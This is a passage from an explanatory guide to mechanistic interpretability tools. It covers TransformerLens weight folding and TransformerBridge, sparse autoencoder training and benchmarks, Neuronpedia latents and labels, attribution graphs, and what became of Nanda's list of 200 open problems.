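Before version 3.0, TransformerLens by default changed a model's weights as it loaded them. Except for rounding errors, the changes did not affect the predicted probabilities, but they altered many of the numbers a researcher would read at the hook points. *Further comments*, a note in the library's documentation, gives the mathematics.

Most of it concerns LayerNorm. For a stream vector $x$, LayerNorm computes

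$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(x) = \hat{x} \odot w + b$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the entries of $x$, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the entries after subtracting the mean. The model learns the scale $w$ and the bias $b$ in training, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

**Folding LayerNorm.** The next layer multiplies this result by a weight matrix $W$ and adds its own bias $c$. Rearranging gives

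$$(\hat{x} \odot w + b)\,W + c = \hat{x}\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W\big) + (bW + c)$$

The two expressions in brackets on the right don't depend on the input, so the library can calculate them once and store them as the layer's new weights and bias. LayerNorm then only computes $\hat{x}$. This doesn't change the layer's output or the model's probabilities, but it does change the weights and the values passed from LayerNorm to the layer.

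Folding also exposes a preference for certain tokens that is otherwise hard to see. OpenAI trained GPT-2 without an output bias, but the bias in its final LayerNorm has the same effect, and folding turns it into a fixed amount added to each token's logit. This amount is large for common tokens (7.03 for the comma) but −3.83 for " RandomRedditor". It is 2.90 for " John" and 1.60 for " Mary", which by itself makes John about 3.7 times as likely as Mary. This is a good reason to use each sentence in both versions, one with John as the right answer and one with Mary, so that John's advantage cancels out in the average.

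TransformerLens centers the weights that write to the residual stream, so it subtracts the mean from every vector that the attention layers, the MLP layers, and the token and position embeddings can add. A contribution of (5, 1, 0), for example, becomes (3, −1, −2). Later layers still receive the same normalized vector $\hat{x}$, because they read the stream through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean anyway. But a researcher who measures the length of the contribution will get 3.74 instead of 5.10.

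Centering the weights depends on LayerNorm subtracting the mean. Llama and many other recent models use a variant called RMSNorm, which only rescales, so shifting every entry by the same amount would change what the next layer receives. The folding function in the `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module has separate switches for biases and centering, and the instructions are to turn both off for RMSNorm.

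**Centering the unembedding.** The unembedding is the matrix of vectors $u_t$ that turns the final stream into logits. The library subtracts the average of these vectors from each of them, which lowers every logit on a given input by the same amount $k$. Softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{z_t-k}}{\sum_s e^{z_s-k}} = \frac{e^{-k}\,e^{z_t}}{e^{-k}\sum_s e^{z_s}} = p_t$$

Centering also leaves the difference between two logits unchanged, so it cannot affect the 3.55 in the names experiment. It does change the logit of " Mary" on its own. Without centering, a head that raised all 50,257 logits by the same amount would seem to make " Mary" more likely, even though it would not change the prediction.

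The library also moves a constant out of each attention head. A head's values include a learned bias, and because its attention weights add up to one, the bias contributes the same amount whichever tokens the head attends to. The library adds these constants to the bias of the whole attention layer. The layer's output stays the same, but setting a head's output to zero no longer removes its constant, so the same ablation code can give different results on the processed and original weights.

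In exact arithmetic, none of these steps affects the probabilities. But computers round numbers, and some models magnify the resulting errors. Mixtral, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and a tiny error can change which ones it uses. In *Special Cases*, the TransformerLens maintainers report that in half precision the errors in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of around 0.002. One of their remedies is to skip the weight processing.

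### Wrapping the original model

The older library ran every model through its own transformer implementation, HookedTransformer. Hook points had the same names and positions in every supported model, so Nanda could rerun the induction-head test on DistilGPT-2 just by changing the model's name. But as Larson notes, any difference between the library's version of a model and the HuggingFace original could introduce errors.

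Version 3.0 avoids this by running the HuggingFace code itself. Its new class, TransformerBridge, wraps the original model using an adapter, which is essentially a map from the library's names to the model's own. For a model built like GPT-2, the adapter maps `embed` to HuggingFace's `transformer.wte`, `blocks` to `transformer.h`, and `unembed` to `lm_head`. The library then attaches hook points to these parts under common names. One adapter works for every model with the same architecture, so the 48 architectures supported at release covered about 9,000 models.

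The first phase of TransformerLens' test suite compares the wrapped model with the plain HuggingFace version, according to the *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module*. Two more phases compare it with the old HookedTransformer, first without weight processing and then with it. In a fourth, GPT-2 Medium scores the text that the model generates, which would reveal a model that loads without an error but produces nonsense.

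The comparison with HookedTransformer is valuable because a model can produce the right outputs even when an adapter attaches a hook point's name to the wrong part. There is no second implementation to catch this error for an architecture that the old library never supported, so researchers working on a newly added model would do well to try a known result first, such as the induction-head test.

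The maintainers are still verifying the 9,000 supported models, and they test text quality only in English. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* lists each model's status and verification date. The main test suite is written for models with the parts of a transformer, so it doesn't cover Mamba models, which process text without attention. The maintainers check those with 81 separate tests, according to the TransformerLens README.

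Weight processing is now optional, which is the change most likely to catch out experienced users. A newly loaded model keeps its original weights, so its logits match HuggingFace's. But the logit lens and methods for calculating each head's direct effect assume processed weights, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give wrong attributions. Someone who updates an old notebook by changing only the line that loads the model may get different numbers without an error message. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing, but it changes the weights permanently, so the model must be reloaded to get the originals back.

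Hook names have changed too. The hook for the stream entering the first layer used to be called `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the old names still work, but according to the compatibility page, they work only on models on which the user has called `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Using the new names avoids this problem.

A common interface cannot remove real differences between models. DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models compress the information that attention heads use, so they lack some of the usual hook points for it. OLMo 2 normalizes after each attention and MLP layer instead of before it, so some hook names refer to a different point in the computation than they do in GPT-2. A researcher who runs the same code on OLMo 2 and GPT-2 could end up comparing two different quantities.

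HookedTransformer still works throughout the 3.x releases, but the maintainers plan to remove it in the next major version, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*. Anyone who wants to rerun the names experiment exactly as Nanda wrote it will then have to install an older release.

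## How do open sparse autoencoders and Neuronpedia work?

Patching can show that the residual stream at one token matters, but not what the numbers in it mean. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the stream into latents that people can examine one at a time, and Neuronpedia gives each latent a web page.

### From activations to latents

An SAE's encoder takes a vector of activations $x$ and computes one number for each latent:

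$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either off or has a positive activation. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by that activation and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the loss

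$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is from the original. The other term, the sparsity penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations, and it discourages having many latents active at once. Training also keeps the decoder's columns at a fixed length. Otherwise, halving every activation and doubling every column would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Nobody specifies which features the latents should match, so people have to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

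This penalty has a side effect. Suppose a single latent with a direction of length 1 accounts for an activation vector of length 3. The loss is then $(3-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 3 - \lambda/2$, so the trained SAE underestimates the true value. Two popular variants avoid this by changing the activation function. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold $\theta$, which it learns in training:

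$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If four latents have the values 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0, ReLU keeps the first three active. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the 3.0, and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 keeps the 3.0 and the 0.4, both unchanged. JumpReLU still needs a penalty during training, but the penalty can be based on the number of active latents instead of their size.

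With any of these variants, using fewer active latents makes the result easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate. An SAE can score well on both sparsity and reconstruction without having useful latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time without explaining anything.

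A more common problem is feature absorption. If the direction of a "pig" latent already includes what the model represents about mammals, the "mammal" latent can stay off when the text is about pigs, which saves one active latent. The "mammal" latent then represents "mammal except pig". Karvonen and colleagues describe how a latent for words starting with S might activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. Its top examples would look perfect, and a researcher using it as a detector would not know which words it missed.

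### Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small

In February 2024 Joseph Bloom released 12 SAEs, one for the residual stream entering each layer of GPT-2 Small (Bloom, 2024, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*). Each SAE has a dictionary 32 times as wide as the stream, which gives 768 × 32 = 24,576 latents. The encoder and decoder each have 768 × 24,576 weights, so with the biases one SAE has about 38 million parameters. All twelve have about 453 million, over three times as many as GPT-2 Small.

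The quality varies by layer:

| Layer | Active latents per token (L0) | Variance explained | Latents that ever activate | Model's loss with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 99.2% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 4 | 33.1 | 95.8% | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 92.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 |

L0 is the usual name for the average number of active latents. At layer 4 it is 33 out of 24,576, or about one in 740. The last column is the model's prediction error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. With the real activations, the error is 3.3.

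L0 rises through most of the model. Bloom used the same $\lambda$ for every layer, although activations get larger in later ones. Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that the squared error grows with the square of the activations' size, while the sparsity penalty grows only in proportion to it, so the pressure toward sparsity was effectively weaker in later layers. The rise in L0 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that later layers represent more features at once.

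These SAEs were cheap to make. Bloom's earlier runs, with about 50,000 latents and a billion tokens of text, took about 20 hours and perhaps $10 of rented computing. The new ones took about three hours each on 300 million tokens. Bloom credited much of the improvement to ghost gradients, an extra training term from Anthropic that revives dead latents (ones that never activate). Within a day of the release, a reader found a mistake in the code for this term. After further tests, Bloom concluded that the SAEs were still quite good, but that they had few dead latents partly because the dictionary was smaller.

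The code grew into SAELens. According to its README, *SAE Lens*, the library can train and load SAEs and generate the pages of examples that people read to interpret latents.

### Judging an SAE

Researchers often convert the loss in the table's last column into a share, called loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. A score of 1 means the reconstruction does no damage. The score can be high even when the reconstruction does noticeable damage, because zeros do so much more. If $H_0$ were 10, for example, Bloom's layer 4 SAE would score 98%, even though its reconstruction raises the loss from 3.3 to 3.44. With that increase, the model gives the correct next token about 13% less probability on (geometric) average.

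Loss recovered also doesn't show whether the latents make sense. Karvonen and colleagues therefore built SAEBench, a benchmark with eight kinds of test:

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text using the reconstruction, at a given sparsity |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's label for a latent predicts which texts activate it |
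| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a given concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Whether the main latent for a first letter misses words that other latents cover |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
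| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's latents damages only that class's classifier |

They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. The best overall were Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activations several times, first with a small part of the dictionary and then with larger and larger parts. This encourages the small part to learn general concepts and the rest to learn specific ones. At typical sparsities, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight tests, but TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would have meant passing over the Matryoshka type.

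Increasing the dictionary size from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to label. It also worsened absorption in every type of SAE, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active latents per token as a reasonable compromise, since no single number was best for every task.

Some of these rankings now look unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the tests in SAEBench, which David Chanin had helped to create. One check scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For sparse probing with one latent, the scores varied so much that a gap of less than 0.035 between two SAEs could easily be chance. A newer version of the test, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five and can detect gaps as small as 0.004.

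SCR and TPP failed more basic checks. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also built an artificial SAE with exactly the right features for a synthetic dataset, but it scored lower than 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs on SCR at its standard setting. Chanin recommends against using either test. Matryoshka SAEs had won five tests, including these two.

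Small design changes are the hardest to judge. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested parts, each from three random starting points. On several tests, a different design scored best from each starting point. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the four designs with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. If someone trains two similar SAEs once each and reports that one scored higher, the difference may be due to chance.

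### Testing SAEs on features that researchers chose

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from features they chose themselves. Their standard dataset, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the features form trees in which a specific feature (say, "golden retriever") can be active only if its parent ("dog") is too.

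The researchers gave each SAE 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They matched each latent to the true feature with the closest direction, then checked whether the two were active on the same samples. They scored this with F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations where the feature is present with the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent is active.

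Matryoshka SAEs again did best, with an F1 of about 0.88, which gives some independent support to the SAEBench result. The trees suit their nested design, but they kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the trees' depth. Ordinary classifiers trained on the right answers reached 0.974, so the SAEs missed information that was available.

The researchers also tested matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time. These had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. Making the features overlap more improved the reconstruction further but worsened the match. This is strong evidence against judging SAEs by reconstruction, because on a real model researchers would see only the improvement in reconstruction.

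Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. Every feature in it is a single direction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing doesn't show that an SAE will work on a real model, because real models may represent some things in other ways.

### One latent on Neuronpedia

Latent 22431 in Bloom's layer 4 SAE has a page on Neuronpedia with the automatic explanation "references to open-source software". An automatic explanation is a short label that a language model writes after reading the texts that most activate a latent. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote this one, and GPT-4o mini later wrote another, "mentions of open source concepts and software".

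Readers of such a page usually start with the list of top-activating texts, which highlights the tokens where the latent is most active. Neuronpedia took the texts for this SAE from 24,576 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long. The page lists the latent's density as 0.013%, so the latent is active on about one token in 7,700, or roughly 400 in the whole sample.

The page also lists the tokens that the latent promotes, calculated in the same way as for the "an" neuron. The top token is " repositories" at 0.96, followed by " alternatives", "projects" and " cod", which makes less sense. The fragment "aciously" is also in the top ten. At the other end, the latent makes "outer" and "ellen" less likely. Some of this is probably noise, because the calculation covers only the latent's direct effect on the output and leaves out the eight layers that process the stream in between.

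Readers can test the label by typing text into the site, which runs the model and shows the latent's activation on each token. For this latent, they could try a sentence about Linux that doesn't contain the words "open source", and another about a journalist's source. If the latent responded only to the phrase itself, the label "references to open-source software" would be too broad.

Users can test how the latent affects the model's output with the steering tool, which adds the latent's direction to the activations at a chosen strength while the model writes. If more of the text then turned to software projects, this would show that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally uses it this way, especially at high strengths that never occur on ordinary text.

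Every latent on Neuronpedia has its own link, which depends only on the model, the SAE and the latent's number (for example, GPT2-Small, 4-res-jb and 22431). A researcher can put the link in a forum post so that readers see the same examples and can run their own tests. Users can also collect latents into lists and share them.

By October 2026, Neuronpedia offered over five terabytes of data and a search across 50 million latents and other vectors. It listed 40 models, up from 11 in March 2025. They range from Pythia-70M to a DeepSeek V4 model. Coverage is uneven. GPT-2 Small has an SAE for every layer, but the SAE sets that Lin announced in May 2026 for Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 models each cover a single middle layer. Researchers still add material for GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists two releases from November 2026.

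### When an automatic explanation misleads

No one could label 50 million latents by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline that writes labels and scores them, with five new scoring methods. SAEBench takes a common approach, in which a language model uses the label to predict which of a set of new texts activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. In Chanin's audit, latents from a widely used Gemma SAE averaged 0.84.

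The label depends on the labeling model's input. Neuronpedia's older method included only the texts with the strongest activations, which Bloom warns "can be very misleading". A latent might also activate more weakly on texts that have nothing in common with those. The two labels for latent 22431 agree, but both came from this older method, so GPT-4o mini's label adds less support than an independent test would.

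Lin describes two mistakes the older method made in labeling latents for Gemma-2-2B. It described one latent as a mix of locations, political words and code, but the tokens that the latent promoted were names of cities. For the other, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote "citation numbers", which described what came before the prediction. The latent was predicting the number 8, which followed the highlighted token in every example.

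Lin's team therefore wrote a method that also shows the labeling model the promoted tokens and the tokens that come next. It produces the labels "cities" and "say 8". Lin expects it to be worse at labeling patterns that run through a long passage, because it relies more on lists of single tokens, though by June 2025 the team hadn't found a case of this. A label is best treated as a guess to test on the latent's page. This matters even more in attribution graphs, where a reader may rely on dozens of labels at once.

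### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Researchers can therefore replace the layer's neurons with the transcoder's latents and calculate how one latent affects another in a later layer.

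Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. This makes the resulting diagrams simpler, because one latent can do work that would otherwise need a copy in each layer, but it is harder to train than a separate transcoder for every layer.

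When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts, all of which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Attribution graphs, which trace the influence of latents on one prompt, therefore include error nodes for the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLPs' output. Adding these differences back reproduces the original model's output exactly.

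Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed circuit-tracer, the library that makes these graphs, in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe how it works. The library runs the model on a prompt and records which latents are active. It then treats two things as fixed at the values they had in that run: where each attention head looked, and how much each normalization step rescaled the stream. With these fixed, the influence of a latent $s$ on a later latent $t$ is a simple product,

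$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of the direct paths between them. Adding up all the influences on $t$ gives the input to its activation function, so each latent's activation has a full account in terms of earlier latents, prompt tokens and error nodes. The library traces back in this way from the likeliest next tokens, by default at most ten.

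The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the software removes the less important ones. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behavior that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes can remain. The user groups similar ones by hand, and two people could reasonably group and name them differently.

In one example, Hanna and colleagues give Gemma-2-2B the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it predicts "Austin". In the graph, a group of latents they labeled "Texas" lies between "Dallas" and the answer. To test whether the model uses these latents to choose the state, they multiplied the latents' activations by −4 and raised California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland to ten times their original value. On a reworded version of the Dallas prompt, the top prediction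 changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. This is good evidence that the model does use them. But the changes were much larger than normal variation, so the result is weak evidence of how much the latents matter at their usual strength.

Making a graph on Neuronpedia takes a few seconds and requires no code. The user types a prompt, hovers over nodes to see their labels, and can share the result as a link. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by June 13, 2025, about two weeks after the release.

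### What a graph leaves out

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only "partially" revealing a model's steps. The biggest gap is attention. The method fixes each head's attention pattern, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found a likely example in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completed with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect its main role was to direct attention, which the graph could not show.

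An extension from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, now fills part of this gap. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (OpenMOSS, 2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head writes along a single direction, so people can label it much like an SAE latent. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia could make graphs with these heads as extra nodes. For each head, the site also lists the pairs of latents that did most to make it attend from one token to another. At launch in April 2026, this worked only for Qwen3-1.7B.

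Error nodes leave another gap. They have no incoming connections, so if much of the influence on an answer comes from them, the graph doesn't explain what produced that influence. Each graph also covers a single prompt, and Hanna and colleagues write that researchers don't yet know how to combine many graphs to explain how a model handles a whole task.

### Descriptions in plain language

Sparse autoencoders describe activations using labels from a fixed dictionary of latents. In May 2026 Anthropic released a method that doesn't need a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training rewards text that lets the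 second copy recover the vector accurately. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true, and the descriptions often include invented details. For example, if the input mentions a historical dynasty, the description may falsely claim that the input names a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually have the right theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens. They read the descriptions for repeated themes and check important conclusions with other methods.

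Neuronpedia lets visitors try this on two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Lin's team also gave the text-writing model the directions of SAE latents. The model had not seen these in training, but it sometimes produced reasonable labels for them. The team doesn't know why this works, and Lin has asked for volunteers to investigate properly.

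## What was on the published lists of open problems, and what became of them?

Researchers without a supervisor need to find their own questions, and from the end of 2022 the obvious place to look was a list of open problems. On December 28 of that year, Nanda published the introduction to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts on nine areas of the field. Each post explains why its area matters, gives research advice and ends with a set of problems.

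### What Nanda asked

Nanda wrote mainly for beginners and graded the problems by difficulty. An A problem should take a few days to two weeks after some preparation. A B problem is within a beginner's reach but needs at least several weeks. A C problem is harder or vaguer and could fill a two- or three-month internship. A D problem is an ambitious but rough idea, so the researcher has to plan the project before starting. Nanda called the grades, and especially the time estimates, very rough guesses. He starred the problems he found most exciting, which he said was entirely personal taste.

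One A problem continues the experiment with two names by checking whether the circuit that the Redwood team found in GPT-2 Small also exists in a family of language models from Stanford. Nanda expected that a beginner could reuse Redwood's code almost unchanged, so most of the new work would be comparing the heads.

One B problem is to train a small transformer to add five-digit numbers and then work out how it does so. Nanda had already found that a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, uses Fourier transforms. He wondered whether ordinary addition works in a similar way. A related problem is to explain why such a model learns each digit of the answer in a separate, sudden jump.

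One of the D problems is about scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model and its training grow. The hypothesis is that the smooth curve is the average of a huge number of tiny, sudden improvements. To test this, a researcher must first choose a model to study and define what counts as a sudden improvement.

### Two tables for keeping track

Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* has one row per problem, with one column for finished posts and papers and another for people who are working on the problem or would like to. Contributors submit entries as comments for Bailey to approve. Bailey asks them to include a date so that readers can tell how old each claim is. Kunvar, another community member, built a version in Coda, an online document editor. Its main table has filters and an extra column for people who want collaborators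 or a mentor.

The Coda table has 339 rows, far more than 200, partly because variants of a question get their own rows. For example, four rows begin with the question of how attention-only models with three or four layers differ from those with two. In May 2026, *Card View for COP*, the page of the Coda document that shows each problem as a card, listed finished work for 13 problems. Another nine were marked as claimed but had no finished work listed.

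| Area | Problems | Grade A | Finished work or a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models (one to four layers) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 | 5 |
| Models trained on algorithmic tasks | 33 | 9 | 6 |
| Superposition | 45 | 6 | 6 |
| Changes during training | 38 | 6 | 0 |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | 10 | 3 |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | 2 |
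| Neurons in language models | 63 | 25 | 0 |
| **Total** | **339** | **64** | **22** |

The spreadsheet has no entries for neurons, the area with the most beginner problems. Many problems in this area involve browsing Nanda's Neuroscope site for something interesting. They probably have no entries because such browsing has no clear point at which to report a result. Problems on algorithmic tasks have a clearer end, such as working out the method used by a network trained to sort short lists. Six of the seven beginner problems in that area had an entry by September 2025.

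The two tables also disagree on how many of the first 98 problems had finished work. The spreadsheet listed about 19, while the Coda table listed only nine. A blank row is therefore poor evidence that nobody has worked on a problem. People often publish without telling whoever keeps the table, and saved copies of these pages can lose links.

Traders bet on the list's progress in a small play-money prediction market, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). When the market opened on July 20, 2023, only 12 problems had existing work. In September 2024 traders put the final figure at 23%. The market resolved at 14% because its creator found 29 problems with logged work and divided by 200. Dividing by the 339 rows instead gives 8.6%.

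"Solved" is also too strong, since any logged work counted. One entry in the Coda table is a hackathon project that its creator calls "rushed and crude". Other problems had good published answers that were missing from both tables. The market measured how often people filled in a form, which is only loosely related to how much research they did.

### Did the list start the research?

Several of the problems now have substantial answers. In most of the cases below, Nanda seems to have predicted what people would study anyway, or described work already under way, rather than prompted the research.

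Problem 2.4 is to work out how a model completes three-letter acronyms. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) did this for GPT-2 Small in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*. They made 800 unlikely acronyms, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)", so that the model couldn't rely on ones it had memorized. On average, the right letter's logit was 2.22 higher than that of the best wrong letter, which corresponds to being about nine times as likely. They then used activation patching with three kinds of corrupted prompt, changing the word whose initial comes next, the words before it, or the letters that the model had already produced.

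The team found a circuit of eight attention heads. Four of them, which the team calls letter movers, attend to the capital letter of the next word and raise the logit of the matching letter in the acronym. When the team replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over the dataset, the model still did the task as well as before. Two of the letter movers, L9H9 and its backup L10H10, also appeared in the names experiment, so the same heads apparently copy both names and initials.

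García-Carrasco and colleagues don't cite Nanda's list. They chose acronyms because the task requires three consecutive predictions, while earlier circuit studies had looked at single predictions. So although the problem was on the list before the paper appeared, the list probably didn't prompt the paper. Nobody linked the paper to the problem afterwards, either. In September 2025 the spreadsheet still had only a Discord user's claim from July 2023.

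The five-digit addition problem also has an answer. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes experiments that each disabled a small model's attention heads at a single step. Each time, mainly one digit of the answer went wrong. The model therefore seems to calculate each digit separately, one step before outputting it.

Long carries make addition difficult. The sum 55555 + 44444 is 99999, but 55555 + 44445 is 100000, so a model that writes from left to right must compute whether the last column carries before it writes the first digit. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, added more such cases to the training data. Most of the resulting models got over 99.999% of problems right, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They compared 46 models that differed in their random starting point, number of layers, number of digits and operation,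 and found that the accurate ones shared one basic circuit. This is much better evidence than a single network could give, because one network's method might be an accident of its training run.

The spreadsheet links the 2023 work to two problems, but this doesn't show that the list inspired the project. One of the links is also loose, because Problem 2.37 is about how larger language models add two-digit numbers, and a small network trained only on sums may do it quite differently.

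Problem 2.2 is about how models continue sequences such as "1 2 3 4" or "Monday, Tuesday". In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues found that two heads are mostly responsible for completing "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Gould, Ong and colleagues later looked at larger models in *Successor Heads* (2023) and found heads that turn a number, day or month into the next one. These successor heads appear in models of different designs and sizes and use a common set of "mod 10" features, which depend on a number's last digit. The spreadsheet lists both projects as "related work", so somebody may have matched them to the problem only after they were finished.

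Problem 2.23 is more closely linked to the research, but Nanda helped answer it himself. The problem asks what negative name movers, heads such as L10H7 that work against the right name, do outside the names task. In 2023 Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy, Nanda and others found that L10H7 lowers the score of a token that earlier layers favor if that token has already appeared in the text. They named this copy suppression. The problem's row was still blank two years later.

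Problem 6.47 was to build on work Conmy had already done on finding circuits automatically. Conmy and others published their method in 2023. Their software tests the connections between a model's parts one by one and discards those that barely affect the output, which replaces much of the patching that the Redwood team did by hand.

The clearest evidence that the list started projects comes from much smaller ones, because the people doing them were choosing from the list when they wrote in the spreadsheet. In May 2024 a student claimed a problem about Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves from a board game, for a bachelor's thesis. Someone else picked the problem on closing brackets as a project for an online course in AI safety, and another entry links to what looks like the final project for a class at Yale. Nanda intended the list for people like these, though few of them are likely to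 have produced a paper.

### Why the list went out of date

On July 19, 2024, Nanda added a note to the introduction saying that he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He gave sparse autoencoders as an example of a topic it was missing, and said he hoped to write a second version someday.

Sparse autoencoders changed more than one area of the list. The 63 problems on neurons date from when neurons were the natural thing for a beginner to study. By 2024, anyone could examine Bloom's latents for GPT-2 Small instead. Another problem was to find out whether GPT-3 could spot the pattern in the texts that most activate a neuron. Language models have since written labels for millions of latents, so the interesting question now is when those labels are wrong.

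Some entries in the table were never updated. Three problems are about a language model that a group called CarperAI planned to train with human feedback, and in May 2026 the table still described the model as "forthcoming". Other problems are almost as worthwhile as they were in 2022. One example is why GPT-2 Small fails without its first MLP layer, although fewer people may now be interested in the answer.

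Nanda's warning also didn't reach everyone who used the list. He put it on the introduction, but the instructions at the top of Bailey's spreadsheet don't include it. At least three people claimed problems in the spreadsheet in 2025, and one chose five-digit addition, although its row already linked to the 2023 solution.

### The lists that followed

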